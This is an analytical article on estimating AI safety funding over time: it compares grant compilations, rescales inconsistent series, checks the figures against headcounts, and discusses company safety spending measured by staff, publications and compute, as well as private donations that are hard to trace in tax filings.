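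The comments show how much the estimates depend on which funders are counted. One reader calculated from the original data that giving to long-term causes, the category that includes AI, fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. Another pointed to a separate compilation of 2023 and 2024, which found that effective altruism funding as a whole had risen once it included Founders Pledge, the Navigation Fund and many smaller funders. The two comparisons cover different years and causes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A fixed list of established funders will miss growth that comes from new ones, while a list that gets longer as the compiler learns of more funders will overstate growth by counting existing money as new.

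A third reader suggested counting the money that recipients received, which would include funding from any donor. The Centre for Effective Altruism did this in 2017, when it was easier with about 50 organisations. Someone who had looked into repeating the count across effective altruism replied that the data were much harder to get than expected.

The most current figures are in Manifund's bulletin, which lists what each major funder gave in 2025 and is expected to give in 2026. As of November 1, 2026, the listed amounts totaled $566m from eight funders for 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient Giving, and $1,852m from thirteen funders for 2026. The 2026 total is 227% higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because most of the 2025 figures are records or estimates of past giving, whereas many of the 2026 figures are plans. Coefficient's 2026 figure is the $1bn it plans to give. Replacing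 that with the $527m of grants that outsiders could trace by November lowers the 2026 total to $1,379m and the growth to 144%.

Two of the thirteen funders, the Astralis Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund, have a dash for 2025. A spreadsheet would probably treat the dash as zero, although Astralis had already deployed money by then. The bulletin also has real zeros, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, and funding that follows those is new.

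The forecasts also moved a lot within a few months. In its summer edition, Manifund forecast $350m from Longview in 2026. It got this full-year figure by doubling the rise in the running total on Longview's website, from $89m at the end of 2025 to $266m in June. The November edition has $200m, a target from a job advertisement that Longview has since removed. Over the same months, the entry for SFF more than doubled, and the entry for Lightcone Commons rose from $20m to $45m. These revisions partly cancel out, and the total for the nine funders with a clear 2026 figure in both editions fell only 5%, from $1,780m to $1,698m. However, two of the thirteen funders account for two-thirds of the forecast total, so a change of plan at either would move it a long way.

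Manifund acknowledges that some money appears in more than one row but expects this to make little difference to the overall picture. That seems right for the 2025 total, but the overlaps can still shift money between years. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6m over three years. BlueDot began making its own grants on a large scale in 2026, so the same dollar can appear under Coefficient in one year and under BlueDot in the next.

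The bulletin is also not entirely consistent about what it counts. Manifund aims to include only AI safety grants, but the $35m it lists for SFF in 2025 covers all of SFF's causes. If AI's share was 86%, as *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found for that year's recommendations, about $30m of that was for AI. The table also leaves out governments, company safety teams and several smaller foundations.

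It is tempting to fill such gaps with whatever other figures are available. But itemised grants have to stay in a separate column from three other kinds of figure, which can't be added to each other either:

- **A funder's yearly total** covers many of the same awards.
- **Investment in safety companies** expects a return, and the company may spend it on ordinary products. The *Overview* reports $25m of venture capital for Conjecture, a startup with a safety team, but estimates that the team cost only $1.2m to $5.5m a year.
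- **Pledges, organisations' budgets and field-wide estimates** overlap with everything else. MIRI's budget of $1.75m in 2016 is already part of the Centre's $6.56m for the field.

### Joining the estimates into one series

Someone who wants a long series will probably start by putting the published figures in order.

| Year | Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Organisations' budgets and company researchers |
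| 2015 | $3.28m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5m | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same, forecast |
| 2019 | $40m | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruism donors, based on a three-year average |
| 2023 | $80m | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Grants from three funds |
| 2025 | $566m | Manifund | Giving by eight funders |

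Funding appears to have grown almost fourfold between 2017 and 2019. The first figure includes company researchers and the second does not, which alone would make growth look too small. But the first figure is also a forecast, which makes growth look too large. The Centre published it in February 2017, a month before Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30m, nearly three times what the Centre expected the whole field to spend that year. The $40m is mostly an average of 2017 to 2019, so it describes a period centred on 2018, one year after the forecast instead of two. None of these estimates applies both methods to the same year, so there is no good way to separate real growth from the change of method, and the growth rate across this gap should be left blank.

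The estimates rise sevenfold, from $80m in 2023 to $566m in 2025, but they don't cover the same funders. Manifund's 2025 figure includes $121m from five funders that are not among the three funds in the 2023 figure. Without them, the 2025 total is $445m, still five and a half times the 2023 figure. Most of the remaining mismatch comes from Coefficient, because the 2023 figure relies on outsiders' filtering of its database and misses much of its spending on training and recruitment.

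Coefficient's giving in 2024 has been estimated both ways. McAleese's count was $63.6m, while the funder's own total was $168m. A year like this, covered by both the old and the new method, is an overlap year. It can be used to rescale the older series:

rescaled old figure = old figure × (new figure for the overlap year ÷ old figure for the overlap year)

The ratio for 2024 is 168 ÷ 63.6, or 2.64. Multiplying the old 2023 figure of $46m by 2.64 gives about $122m.

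| Year | Old count | Coefficient's own total | Joined without rescaling | Joined with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46m | – | $46m | $122m |
| 2024 | $63.6m | $168m | $63.6m | $168m |
| 2025 | – | $351m | $351m | $351m |

With rescaling, Coefficient's funding grows by 38% in 2024 and 109% in 2025, but without it the 2025 growth rate becomes 452%. Switching to the new figures in 2024 instead would only move the false jump to that year, giving growth of 265% and then 109%. Volatility measures depend on differences between growth rates, so joining the old and new figures without rescaling in either year would greatly exaggerate volatility.

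The three funders together gave about $160m in 2023 and $387m in 2025, based on the rescaled figure for Coefficient and the funds' own totals for SFF and the LTFF. The 2025 total is about 2.4 times the 2023 total, compared with seven times in the raw estimates. The SFF and LTFF totals include some grants to other causes, but these are too small to change the result much.

Rescaling assumes that the old method missed the same share of the money every year, which is doubtful here for two reasons. First, McAleese made the 2024 count in January 2025, before all of that year's grants had reached the database, while the 2023 records had more time to fill up. If a complete count by the old method had found $80m for 2024, the ratio would be 2.1, the rescaled 2023 figure would be $97m, and growth in 2024 would be 74% instead of 38%. Second, the old method caught technical research fairly well and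 training poorly, so its coverage would change whenever Coefficient shifted money between them. With a second overlap year, the compiler could check whether the ratio had stayed the same.

Multiplying a series by a constant leaves its growth rates unchanged, so the rescaled series has the growth rates of the old count up to 2024 and those of Coefficient's totals afterwards. Someone who only needs growth rates can therefore skip the rescaling, provided they never calculate a growth rate from two figures made by different methods.

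Breaks of this kind also occur inside a single compilation. McAleese puts SFF's AI safety giving at $30m in 2023, including Lightspeed Grants, a separate program funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, but the $13.2m figure for 2024 is based on SFF's main round alone. By these figures SFF's giving fell by 56%, although SFF's own chart shows a rise from $33m to $41m across all causes. The error is large enough to hide the field's growth. In McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave $76m in 2023 and $77m in 2024, but substituting SFF's own totals gives $79m and $105m.

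Inflation can also introduce a smaller break between estimates. *Historical EA funding data* uses 2025 dollars, while the other estimates are not adjusted for inflation. US prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so a 2019 figure from an inflation-adjusted series isn't comparable with an unadjusted one without conversion.

### Headcount as a check

If funding grew several-fold, the number of people working in the field should also have grown, and that number can be estimated without grant records. In 2022, McAleese counted about 400 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), he counted about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total rose 2.75-fold in three years, or about 40% a year. This roughly matches the growth in funding, though part of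 the increase comes from organisations that the first count missed.

For each organisation, McAleese looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, and made an intuitive guess. Readers found that Apart Research appeared twice in the technical dataset, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other, and some thought the counts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were low.

The headcount is still worth comparing with the money. At the Centre for Effective Altruism's old figure of $300,000 per company researcher, 1,100 people would cost $330m a year. Manifund's funders gave $566m in 2025, even though they don't pay the many people in the count who work at AI companies. The count is probably too low. A reader inferred from McAleese's upward revisions that he might be missing 50% to 100% as many people again. Applied to the technical staff, this would raise the total to between 1,400 and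 1,700 people and the cost to between $420m and $510m. Some of the $566m is probably also for later years, as with BlueDot's three-year grant. The field therefore seems unlikely to have spent $566m of grant money in 2025, even if funders awarded that much.

The yearly headcounts are much weaker evidence, because McAleese mostly did not observe them. He took each organisation's staff number in 2025 and applied it to every year since the organisation was founded. For example, the dataset lists 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind, so the model includes 30 in 2010, the year the company was founded. McAleese agreed with a reader that this makes the early figures too high. His 2022 version had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew evenly to its current size. A reader noticed that the estimate for technical researchers in 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100 between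 the two versions. McAleese suggested that this was due to the change of method and the larger number of organisations in the new dataset.

The change of method also affects the estimated growth rate. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese wrote that the number of technical researchers grew by 28% a year in the earlier model. In the 2025 model, it grows by 21%. The new dataset differs in other ways too, but using today's larger team sizes for past years would by itself make growth look slower.

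Headcounts by different people are no easier to combine into one series than funding estimates. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 430 people worked on AI in 2019, by applying survey responses from effective altruists to an estimate of the number of highly engaged members in the movement. Comparing this with McAleese's estimate of 400 for 2022 would imply that the field shrank slightly, but he found that the number of organisations rose quickly during that period.

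A headcount series built from current staff numbers changes only when an organisation opens or closes, so it cannot show one-year swings in staffing within an organisation. For example, an organisation with 10 employees in 2021, 40 in 2022 and 20 in 2025 would appear in the series with 20 employees in every year.

Even accurate yearly counts would miss many swings in grants. An organisation that receives three years of funding at once doesn't spend it all on hiring immediately, and one that loses a grant can often keep its staff for a while on its reserves. The FTX Future Fund awarded about $32m to AI safety in 2022 and nothing in 2023. McAleese's series would show this drop only if it had forced organisations to close, and even then it would show how many people they had employed rather than the amount of funding lost.

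## Safety spending inside AI companies

Grant records leave out the safety work that AI companies do themselves, because companies pay for it from their general payroll and computing budgets. Outsiders can try to estimate this spending from staff numbers, publications or computing use. Their estimates range from about $32m a year for four companies together to several hundred million dollars in six months for one.

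### What company accounts show

US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but not what the research was for. Even a company that wanted to separate out its safety spending would find it hard, because much safety work also improves the product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* credits OpenAI with inventing RLHF and counts the technique among AI companies' contributions to safety. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists RLHF under immediate product safety, separately from forward-looking research. RLHF also makes a chatbot more useful to paying customers, so a company could reasonably enter its cost under safety, product development,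 or partly under each.

Computing power, or compute, is at least as hard to divide. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) says that Anthropic treats all its chips as "a single, fungible pool" and moves them between research, building models, paying customers and its own staff's use. The same chips can run a safety experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon, so unless the company logs what each job was for, its bills for chips and electricity won't show how much it spent on safety.

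Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before its initial public offering. In the first half of 2026, it had compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945bn and revenue of $16.286bn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The reports and analyses cited here give no figure from the filing for safety spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists ten main points from a close reading. They cover how Anthropic describes the dangers of AI, which Mowshowitz thinks it plays down, but not what it spends on reducing them. Unless the filing's detailed notes include an amount for safety, the filing provides only a total from which safety spending might be estimated.

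Some of the larger numbers in the filing would badly distort a yearly series. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567bn on compute, while Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800bn. Both figures are for future use, and even the smaller one is 63 times the expense for the half-year. Anthropic also recorded a loss of about $80bn, although its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9bn. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to a rise in the company's value, which forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors. Anyone who estimated safety spending as a fixed share of Anthropic's total costs would have to remove that loss first.

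### Staff multiplied by cost

The oldest method multiplies the number of safety researchers by what each one costs:

company safety spending = team size × average salary × multiplier for other costs

The multiplier covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and compute. For *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese assumed that taxes and benefits add about 30% to a salary, then used two nonprofits' tax returns to estimate the rest. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. He chose a multiplier of two and applied it to four companies.

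| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6m–$15m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9m–$20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2m–$32m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2m–$5.5m |
| All four | | | | $32m (range $19m–$54m) |

Anthropic's cost per person should be $720,000 if the multiplier is two, but correcting the figure would add only about $3m for a team of 25. The choice of multiplier matters more, since MIRI's ratio would lower the total to about $26m and Redwood's would raise it to about $53m.

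Team size has an even larger effect. With the costs per person unchanged, the four companies spend $12.5m if each has the smallest team in its range and $48.5m if each has the largest. McAleese's range for the total is narrower than the sum of the company ranges, which runs from about $12m to $73m. His model presumably treats the guesses as independent, so an overestimate for one company can offset an underestimate for another. But the errors may well go in the same direction. For instance, someone who defines safety research too narrowly will undercount the team at every company.

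Compute is the least reliable part of the calculation. McAleese called his total conservative because he expected companies such as OpenAI to spend much more on compute than nonprofits do. The midpoints of his team-size ranges add up to 60 people. If each person used $1m more compute a year than the multiplier includes, the total would rise from $32m to $92m.

More recent team sizes would help, but companies mostly don't publish them. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on its safety teams, counting each person once. Five of the nine companies returned the survey. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the only number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without sizes, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and automated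 alignment research. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without sizes. The published table has no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

The remaining evidence is outside counts, such as McAleese's 2025 headcount, which puts Google DeepMind's safety staff at 30. At the old figure of $400,000 per person, they would cost $12m a year, compared with $5m at the midpoint of his earlier range. An unknown part of this 140% increase comes from a better estimate of the size of a team that already existed.

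Changes in the assumed cost per person can also make spending appear to grow. McAleese assumed $600,000 per researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the Centre for Effective Altruism's earlier figure. Joining the two estimates would show spending at those companies doubling even if the number of researchers had stayed the same. Pay and compute per researcher probably rose in those years, but neither estimate measured the increase.

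The method also misses money that companies spend on outsiders. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives independent testers free credits to use its models, and Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers. The cost of credits depends on whether one uses the customer price or the company's cost of running the model. OpenAI also has a $2m grant budget for research on AI and mental health. A company might well report such grants as safety spending, but they fall outside most definitions of AI safety funding.

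### Share of publications

Companies publish research more readily than budgets, so another approach is to measure how much of their published research is about safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave only the title of each item to a language model, Gemini Flash 3, which assigned probabilities to three topics: safety, capabilities (making AI more powerful) and other. He then rounded the safety probability so that each item counted as either safety or not. For each company, he fitted a curve made of connected straight lines to estimate how likely a new publication was to be about safety at any given time.

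The safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke considers Anthropic's decline very robust and thinks its reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023. But he notes that the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the data are weak evidence for ranking them.

Part of the decline in Anthropic's measured safety share may come from where it publishes. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. If Anthropic moved safety posts there over time, the measured share would fall even if it did as much safety research as before. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog. He also suggested that the teams building products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming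 tool, may have begun to publish more.

Another commenter argued that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors improve their best models but do publish much of their safety work, so the safety share of publications is probably higher than the safety share of research. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models, which lowers the safety share of its publications. Finke replied that he expected successful results to come out after a delay of about six months, and the commenter answered that they mostly don't. If the commenter is right, a change in secrecy could be mistaken for a change in safety spending.

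Even an accurate share of publications would be a poor measure of spending, because a short essay counts the same as an experiment that used thousands of chips. The share can also fall while spending rises. If a company's research budget triples while the safety share falls from 50% to 40%, its safety spending rises by 140%.

The study is especially poorly suited to measuring volatility. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke's fitted curve reduces this noise by assuming the share changes continuously, but it would also flatten a real one-year jump.

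### Share of compute

Compute is a closer proxy for spending than publications are, since a company pays for every chip it uses. The best-known public figure comes from OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to do the work.

The pledge is hard to turn into yearly amounts. The 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, not to everything it would acquire later. Suppose the compute secured by 2023 provided 100 units of capacity a year, and the company's total capacity then doubled every year. If the pledge meant 20 units each year, the team would get 20% of capacity in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the team would get five units a year, or 5% of capacity in the first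 year and 0.6% in the fourth. Either way, the share falls while the amount stays constant, so a small share of OpenAI's current compute would not be enough to prove that it had broken the pledge.

There is other evidence that the team received less compute than it needed. Jan Leike, who co-led it, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been struggling for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike gave no amount, so his account doesn't provide a figure for a funding series. Recording the pledge as spending would show four years of steady funding, although the team lasted less than a year.

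Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three measures to help the public follow AI development. The 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20% because Anthropic's figure covers actual use during one week and excludes compute that serves customers, while OpenAI's was a promised share of all the compute it had secured.

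Getting a rough dollar amount from the 6% and the filing requires guessing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Gan assumes 55% in a model of a leading AI company, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety. Gan also reports that, in one such company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. The table below applies research shares of 50% and 73% to Anthropic's $8.945bn, using safety shares a little below and above 6%.

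| Safety share of research compute | If research uses 50% of compute | If research uses 73% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $179m | $261m |
| 6% | $268m | $392m |
| 8% | $358m | $522m |

These amounts are for six months and exclude salaries. At 6%, the yearly rate would be between about $540m and $780m, which is similar to or higher than the $566m that Manifund's eight funders gave to the whole field in 2025. The July week falls just after the half-year that the expense covers, and "safety work" may include projects that those funders wouldn't count. Still, company compute is probably so large that leaving it out gives a very incomplete picture of the field's resources. The result also suggests that McAleese's $32m is far too low for 2026, although it may have been reasonable when he made the estimate, since the companies have grown so much since then.

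A single week is also a poor guide to a year. Suppose safety researchers always use six units of compute and other researchers use 94 while they are training a large model, which gives safety a 6% share. If the training run ends and the other researchers need only 44 units, the safety share doubles to 12%, although safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

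Measured safety spending inside a company also depends on what counts as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of what a company might disclose. In it, capability research takes 64% of all compute, serving customers takes 19%, and other research, including safety, takes 4%. Another 4% runs safeguard classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses of a model. Counting the classifiers as safety work would at least double the safety total.

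Counting classifiers as safety would also tie safety spending to sales. In a second version of the example, the company moves compute from capability research to other uses, and customers' share rises to 51%. The classifiers' share rises almost in proportion, to 11%, presumably because there is more customer traffic to screen. The company could therefore report a large increase in safety spending after a good year for sales, even if its safety research stayed the same.

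A written definition would make such figures more comparable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one for rules that would limit capability research. They want it to work even if companies relabel projects to avoid the limit, so they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities than miss one that speeds up AI. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but a safety funding estimate based on their definition would be too low, because it would exclude borderline safety projects and most of the cost of people who write policy or run small experiments.

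### What a yearly series would require

None of these methods yet gives a yearly series in dollars. The staff method gives rough levels for a few separate years, each with its own assumptions about who counts and what they cost. Finke's publication data cover several consecutive years but measure a smoothed share of titles. The compute method covers only one week of observed use at one company. A volatility figure for AI safety funding therefore has to leave out company spending, and including it could make the total either more or less volatile.

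A few disclosures from each large company would be enough to change this:

- Total compute expense for the year, with the average share that went to safety research over all twelve months
- The average number of full-time safety staff and their total pay, with stock awards shown separately because their reported cost depends on the company's share price
- Payments to outside researchers and testers, listed by recipient so that a compiler can remove any that also appear in grant records
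- A definition of safety work that puts product safeguards on a separate line, with earlier years restated whenever the definition changes

Yearly spending would be the compute expense multiplied by the safety share, plus staff pay and outside payments. Three consecutive years of such reports would give two growth rates, the minimum needed to see whether growth varies. The amounts wouldn't have to be exact, since a constant percentage error doesn't affect growth rates.

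Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes something close to the first item. Companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would check that the compute they can see is used as reported and that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland wants these checks mainly so that governments or companies can enforce limits on AI development, and he considers public reports desirable but not essential for that purpose. A funding series would need the public reports but could tolerate weaker checks, since a small amount of hidden compute would barely affect a yearly total.

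## Private donations that leave little record

Wealthy donors can give millions to AI safety without appearing on any public list of grants. Some of this money turns up later in tax filings, often under an intermediary's name, and some appears only as part of a recipient's total income. Of the $566m that Manifund lists for 2025, $105m came from Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which publish only some of their grants or none. The 2026 forecast includes $440m from these three and the Astralis Foundation.

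### What US tax filings contain

A US charity that raises money from many donors files a yearly Form 990. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company, files Form 990-PF. Charities with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

Form 990-PF is more useful than Form 990 for tracing donors. It lists a foundation's grants, and the public copy names the foundation's own donors. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* refers readers to the yearly 990-PF for comprehensive details. Form 990 lists a charity's larger grants to other US organisations, but the public copy leaves out the names of the charity's donors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received $13.6m in contributions in 2024, and the public copy of its return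 doesn't show who gave the money.

Both forms arrive late. A charity whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can extend that to mid-November. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, filed its 2022 return on November 15, 2023, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, added it the following January. A donation made in January 2022 therefore took two years to become visible there. METR's latest figures on ProPublica are for 2024, so its filings can't yet help check the large rise in AI safety funding in 2025.

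### How donations stay off the lists

Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity called a sponsor. The donor gives money or shares to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants from the account later. The sponsor's Form 990 lists who received the grants, but not whose account they came from. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page compiled from tax filings, shows that the center received $216,000 from the sponsor Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Any of Vanguard Charitable's account holders could have recommended that grant, and the money may have been in the account for years.

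A gift through a company can leave even less of a record. A company's charitable foundation files a public 990-PF, but an ordinary company's tax return is confidential. Unless someone announces the gift, it appears only as part of the recipient's income. Even an announced gift can be hard to value. In October 2026 Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, committed computing power that it valued at $250m over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50m a year, but the actual amount each year depends on how much computing power the researchers use and how it is priced.

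When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Coefficient expects to have made hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027, according to the malaria charity's website as relayed by Manifund. A list of AI safety grants would miss any of this money that funds safety work, and the charity would receive shares of uncertain value.

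Donors can also ask a recipient not to name them. When Lightcone Commons announced its first grant round in July 2026, its list of funders included two anonymous donors, one giving at least $3m and the other at least $2m. By November its website no longer listed them or most of the other funders' amounts. Anyone who hadn't saved the July announcement would have missed at least $5m.

Advisers such as Longview recommend grants that their clients often pay for directly, so the tax record depends on how each client gives. Longview directed at most about $30m in 2024, judging by its statement that the 2025 amount was more than twice as large. But Impala's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc* lists only five grants from Longview's US charity that year, totaling $455,100, or roughly 2% of that amount. Some of the rest may have gone through a separate UK company that also uses the Longview Philanthropy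 name. Coefficient also advises outside donors. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists wanted to hear about grants it recommended.

Foundations outside the US generally file neither form. Macroscopic is Swiss, and Astralis consists of a UK nonprofit and a Swedish foundation. If either gives to a US charity, the charity's public return includes the income but doesn't identify the donor. Recipients sometimes disclose the donor themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for instance, says that Macroscopic committed $15m to it.

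### Four partly visible funders

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | $60m | $200m | How much is for AI safety |
| Macroscopic | $30m | Up to $100m | How much goes to other causes or investments |
| Astralis | Not published | About $100m | Whether the money is raised, promised or paid |
| AISTOF | $15m | $25m or $40m | Both years are outsiders' estimates |

Longview's $60m comes from a staff member's statement in late 2025 that it had directed over $60m that year. In August 2026 Longview put the 2025 figure at over $75m. Manifund doesn't use this higher figure because it covers all causes, but the earlier statement doesn't single out AI either. The two figures may well be an early and a late count of the same money, including grants on nuclear weapons. If so, comparing the early count for 2025 with a full count for 2026 would show an increase of about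 25% even if Longview directed the same amount in both years.

Longview publishes a little more about one of its private funds, which raised $20m and paid $11.1m to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The fund's total for this period is therefore almost twice as large when measured by gifts received instead of grants paid. Longview offers people considering a donation of over $100,000 its report on these grants.

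Macroscopic gave around $30m in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The $100m for 2026 is a ceiling, which Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes as covering both grants and investments, and animal welfare as well as AI. If Macroscopic gives $50m in grants in 2026, its grants will have grown by 67%, rather than the 233% they would grow if they reached $100m. Its AI safety grants could have grown by more or less than 67%.

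Astralis's funding is hard to assign to particular years. Escape the City's *Astralis Foundation*, an early recruitment page, forecast $15m to $45m for the first year. A later notice, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Governance Fund Lead*, reported more than $20m from 15 donors, already passed on to 14 organisations. By August 2026 Astralis said it had deployed more than $30m in its first 18 months and "mobilized" over $60m in 2026. If those 18 months ran from July 2024 to December 2025, an even pace would put $20m in 2025, but the figure would be closer to $30m if Astralis made almost all of the grants in the second half of the period. Reaching $100m in 2026 would then mean growth of 400% or 233%, respectively. Astralis's goal for 2027 is $100m in grants, which would be no growth from that 2026 level if "mobilized" also means granted.

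AISTOF makes grants to fill urgent gaps. An older staff profile, Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, says the fund had raised over $10m and disbursed over $7m since September 2023. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* now says it has raised over $30m and committed more than 150 grants, but only $4.6m went through Manifund's platform, where outsiders can see it. Trace estimates a total of $47m but itemises only 9% of it. Its estimates of $15m for 2025 and $25m for 2026 leave $7m for earlier years, which matches the amount disbursed in the older profile. The $47m total is well above the $30m the fund says it has raised, though the fund's figure may be out of date.

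AISTOF's growth rate for 2026 depends on the source. Trace's estimates imply 67%, while the $40m forecast in Manifund's bulletin implies 167%. The grants visible on Manifund's platform rose from $1.75m in 2025 to $2.77m in the first ten months of 2026, which would mean full-year growth of 90% if the pace continues. But the fund may have changed the share of its giving that goes through that platform.

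### What rounded guesses do to volatility

Trace's yearly estimates for AISTOF look rounded, and rounding can hide swings or create them. Suppose an outsider estimates a fund's giving each year to the nearest $5m. If the fund gives $13m, $17m and $13m in successive years, the estimate is $15m every year, which hides a rise of 31% and a fall of 24%. If it gives $12.4m, $12.6m and $12.4m, the estimates are $10m, $15m and $10m, so giving that changed by less than 2% a year seems to rise by half and then fall by a third.

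If AISTOF's figures of $15m for 2025 and $25m for 2026 are each correct to the nearest $5m, its growth could be anywhere from 29% to 120%. Rounding hardly affects the field's 2025 total, because AISTOF is less than 3% of it. Errors in the larger funders' figures would affect the field's total more. An error of $50m in Longview's 2026 figure, for example, would equal 9% of all the funding Manifund lists for 2025.

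### Working back from recipients

Recipients' income includes money from every kind of donor, so it offers another way to estimate what the lists miss:

unlisted donations = recipients' income from donations − grants already in the compiler's total

The Center for AI Safety had revenue of $10,235,085 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* (2026). Grantable found eight grants to it in other organisations' filings for that year.

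| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $10,235,085 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | −$1,050,540 |
| Georgetown University | −$360,869 |
| OpenAI Foundation | −$333,333 |
| Vanguard Charitable | −$216,000 |
| Manifold for Charity | −$190,000 |
| Three smaller grants | −$151,000 |
| Remainder | $7,933,343 |

About 78% of the revenue doesn't match any grant in the filings. This share overstates private giving, because revenue can include interest and fees, and some of the donations may be on lists that funders publish themselves. A compiler would have to subtract these amounts too to estimate private giving that leaves little record.

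Subtracting everything in the table would also be a mistake. Vanguard's $216,000 came from an account holder who probably isn't on any AI safety list, so that money should stay in the estimate. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is harder to classify because it runs donor-advised funds but also pays out grants that Coefficient has approved, which may already be in Coefficient's total. The table's third donor-advised fund sponsor is Daffy, whose $50,000 is among the smaller grants. If none of the three sponsors' money is in the compiler's total, the remainder rises to $9.25m.

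Money that passes through several organisations causes double counting on the recipients' side as well. Georgetown's payment was a subaward, which is part of a grant the university had itself received. Manifold for Charity is Manifund's legal name, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 of its money to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, so adding up both recipients' income counts that amount twice. But the laboratory's income would be hard to find, because a university's tax return covers the whole institution.

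Estimates of unlisted giving can also be wrong because a donor and a recipient may record the same grant in different years. Grantable lists a $5.16m grant from Good Ventures to the Center under 2023. The Center reported $6.66m in contributions for 2022. If the Center recorded the grant when Good Ventures promised it in 2022, and Good Ventures recorded it when it paid in 2023, the grant should be subtracted from the Center's 2022 income, leaving $1.5m to explain for that year. Subtracting it from 2023 instead would overstate unlisted giving by $5.16m in 2022 and understate it by the same amount in 2023, creating a false swing between the two years.

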